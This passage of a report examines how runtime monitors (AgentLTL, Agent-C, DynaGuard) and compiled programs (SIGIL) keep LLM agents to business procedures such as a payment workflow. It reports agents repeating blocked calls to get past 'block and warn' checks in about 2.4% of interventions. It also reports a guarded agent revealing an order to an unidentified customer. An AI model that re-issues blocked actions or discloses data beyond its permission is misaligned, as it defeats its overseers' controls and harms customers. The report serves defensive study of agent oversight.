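|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent takes the right branch and avoids the forbidden one. | 2 |
| Arguments from the prompt | The agent uses the values it was given. | 1.5 |
| Whole sequence | All the required calls come in the right order. | 4 |
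| Pairs of calls | One particular call comes before another. | 3 |
| Number of calls | The agent makes each call the right number of times. | 3 |
| Exact arguments | Every value is right, including those calculated from earlier results. | 1 |

The compliance score is:

C = 1 − (total weight of broken constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

With one constraint of each type, the total weight is 14.5. An agent that breaks only the whole-sequence constraint scores 1 − 4/14.5, or about 0.72.

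Before each call, AgentLTL does the following:

1. It adds the proposed call to the list of calls so far.
2. It checks every constraint that an unfinished run can definitely break. Constraints on what must eventually happen have to wait until the end, as in Agent-C.
3. If the call breaks a constraint, AgentLTL responds according to that constraint's severity. Otherwise, it carries out the call.

There are four possible responses:

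- **Hard stop:** refuse the call and end the run.
- **Soft block:** refuse the call and explain why, but end the run after repeated violations.
- **Block and warn:** refuse the call with a warning, but allow it if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged.
- **Tolerate:** log a warning and carry out the call.

The researchers tested "block and warn" and "soft block", the latter with a limit of three violations of the same constraint. They ran each of seven models 360 times per setting, using invented arithmetic tools.

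| Model | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, block and warn | Compliance, soft block | Correct answers, no enforcement (%) | Correct answers, block and warn (%) | Correct answers, soft block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8 | 91.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
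| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6 | 78.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4 | 71.1 | 64.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 59.7 |

Block and warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, but five models gave fewer correct answers. The average share of correct answers rose by about two percentage points only because of large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Soft block reduced correct answers for every model.

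Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually got the right answer but met only 15.3% of the constraints on the whole sequence of actions. Each task's constraints came from a single reference run, so they probably penalised some harmless changes of order. A firm that based its rules on one employee's routine could have the same problem.

The paper measures the overhead of enforcement in extra tool calls, not tokens or money. Block and warn added about six calls per run for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about ten for Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

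Agents rarely used the override, repeating the blocked call in about 2.4% of roughly 135,000 interventions. But one repeat is enough to send an early payment, so block and warn does not count as a check the agent can't skip. For payments, Fabrikam should refuse every invalid call and pass the case to a person if the agent keeps trying.

Halting the run keeps the blocked call from taking effect, but it isn't necessarily safer for the rest of the work. *AgentLTL* warns that stopping partway through a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, if AgentLTL halts an agent after it cancels an order but before it creates the replacement, the factory may get no parts.

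Training a model on the same score can also make it break fewer rules. After training, the small model Qwen3-4B gave correct answers in 57.2% of benchmark runs, up from 13.4%, and its compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775. Training doesn't block the remaining violations, so a firm would still need a check on payments.

### Turning a written procedure into a program

A check that refuses bad calls does nothing about missing ones, which were the most common failure in CRM-Agent-Bench. Dantanarayana and colleagues address this by turning the procedure into a program that makes the required calls itself. Their compiler, SIGIL, works in four stages:

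1. A language model reads the written procedure and lists its requirements, with their conditions and the text they came from. A second pass looks for omissions.
2. The model arranges the steps in a graph that shows their order, their branches and the data each one needs.
3. SIGIL checks the graph for problems such as missing tools, incompatible data and requirements that have no corresponding step. It repairs what it can and rejects the rest.
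4. Fixed rules convert the graph into a program without further use of a model.

The program uses ordinary code or existing tools where it can. If a step needs judgement, such as deciding whether a document contains health data, the program calls a model for that one result. If the procedure leaves open how to do a whole subtask, the program passes it to an agent.

At Fabrikam, the program would look up the receipt and could reach the payment step only if it found a matching one. A model might help read the invoice, but it would not decide whether to check the receipt.

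Dantanarayana and colleagues tested this on 11 public procedures for compliance work. Agents that read the original text met an average of 26.2% to 54.0% of the requirements, depending on the model. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four models scored 100%. Programs compiled by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 96.4% to 100%.

The perfect score deserves some caution. Only 83.7% of the requirements in the Opus-compiled programs became part of the program's structure, and the rest remained instructions to a model. Surprisingly, even Llama-3.1-8B always followed those instructions. GPT-5 judged the runs and could read the program's code as well as the log, which may have biased it toward compiled programs. However, domain experts had reviewed the reference requirements, so these were independent of the compiler.

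Compiled programs also helped on SkillsBench, a broader benchmark that scores completed work. The average share of checks passed rose most for GPT-4o (about 36 percentage points) and Llama-3.1-8B (about 34). It rose by about 21 points for Claude Opus 5 and only 3.5 for GLM-5.2.

On the compliance procedures, three of the models used 21% to 45% fewer tokens with the compiled programs, because each model call contained only what that step needed. Llama-3.1-8B used 2.13 times as many, because it no longer stopped before finishing the work. These figures exclude the tokens used for compiling, which matter less if the firm uses the program often.

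### Who writes the rules, and what if they are wrong?

All three systems depend on someone describing the procedure correctly. Agent-C's guarantee covers only the rules it is given, so if nobody writes a rule about receipts, it will allow early payments. Describing a procedure is expensive because it requires knowledge of both the business and the software. Forrester reports that only 7% of enterprise ERP decision-makers run a single ERP installation, so many firms would also have to reconcile different versions of the same process.

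Language models can help write the rules. In the Agent-C study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote rules from the shop's policy, a list of tools and an example rule. Using these rules on ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-8B achieved full compliance and completed 42.1% of tasks, the same results as with the human-written rules.

That test could easily miss a security problem. One published rule controls access to a customer's details. The human-written version requires the details to belong to the customer the agent has identified, but the model's version appears to require only that the agent has identified somebody. Ordinary customers don't ask for other people's details, so the tests would not reveal the difference. A person should review the rules, and the tests should include attempts to break them.

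Wrong rules can also block valid work. The Agent-C paper compares its system with DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge whether each call follows the policy. On the retail tasks, DynaGuard raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 37.7% to 77.1%, but the share of tasks completed within the rules fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. In one run with a smaller model, DynaGuard rejected many calls but still let the agent reveal an order to a customer whom the agent had not identified.

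Precise rules avoid inconsistent judgements, but they can block valid actions. "Pay only after a matching receipt" would stop every prepayment, including those a supplier legitimately requires. Fabrikam could first run the rule in AgentLTL's tolerate mode, which logs violations without blocking them. If the log contained valid prepayments, Fabrikam could add an exception for orders on which a manager has approved payment in advance. During the trial, Fabrikam would have to either accept the risk of early payments or have a person review every payment.

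A fixed workflow also loses some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. SIGIL keeps part of it by giving open-ended subtasks to an agent, but the program still can't follow a sequence of steps that the written procedure omits. Workday's customers, for example, sometimes receive goods before they have issued the purchase order. If this happens at Fabrikam, a program that always creates the purchase order first may be unable to continue.

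Firms can let an agent search for suppliers, compare offers and draft an order in any sequence, because mistakes at that stage are easy to correct. Strict checks are most useful just before a step that is hard to reverse, such as sending the order, posting the receipt or releasing the payment. If a check blocks an unusual but valid case, a person with the right authority can complete that step.
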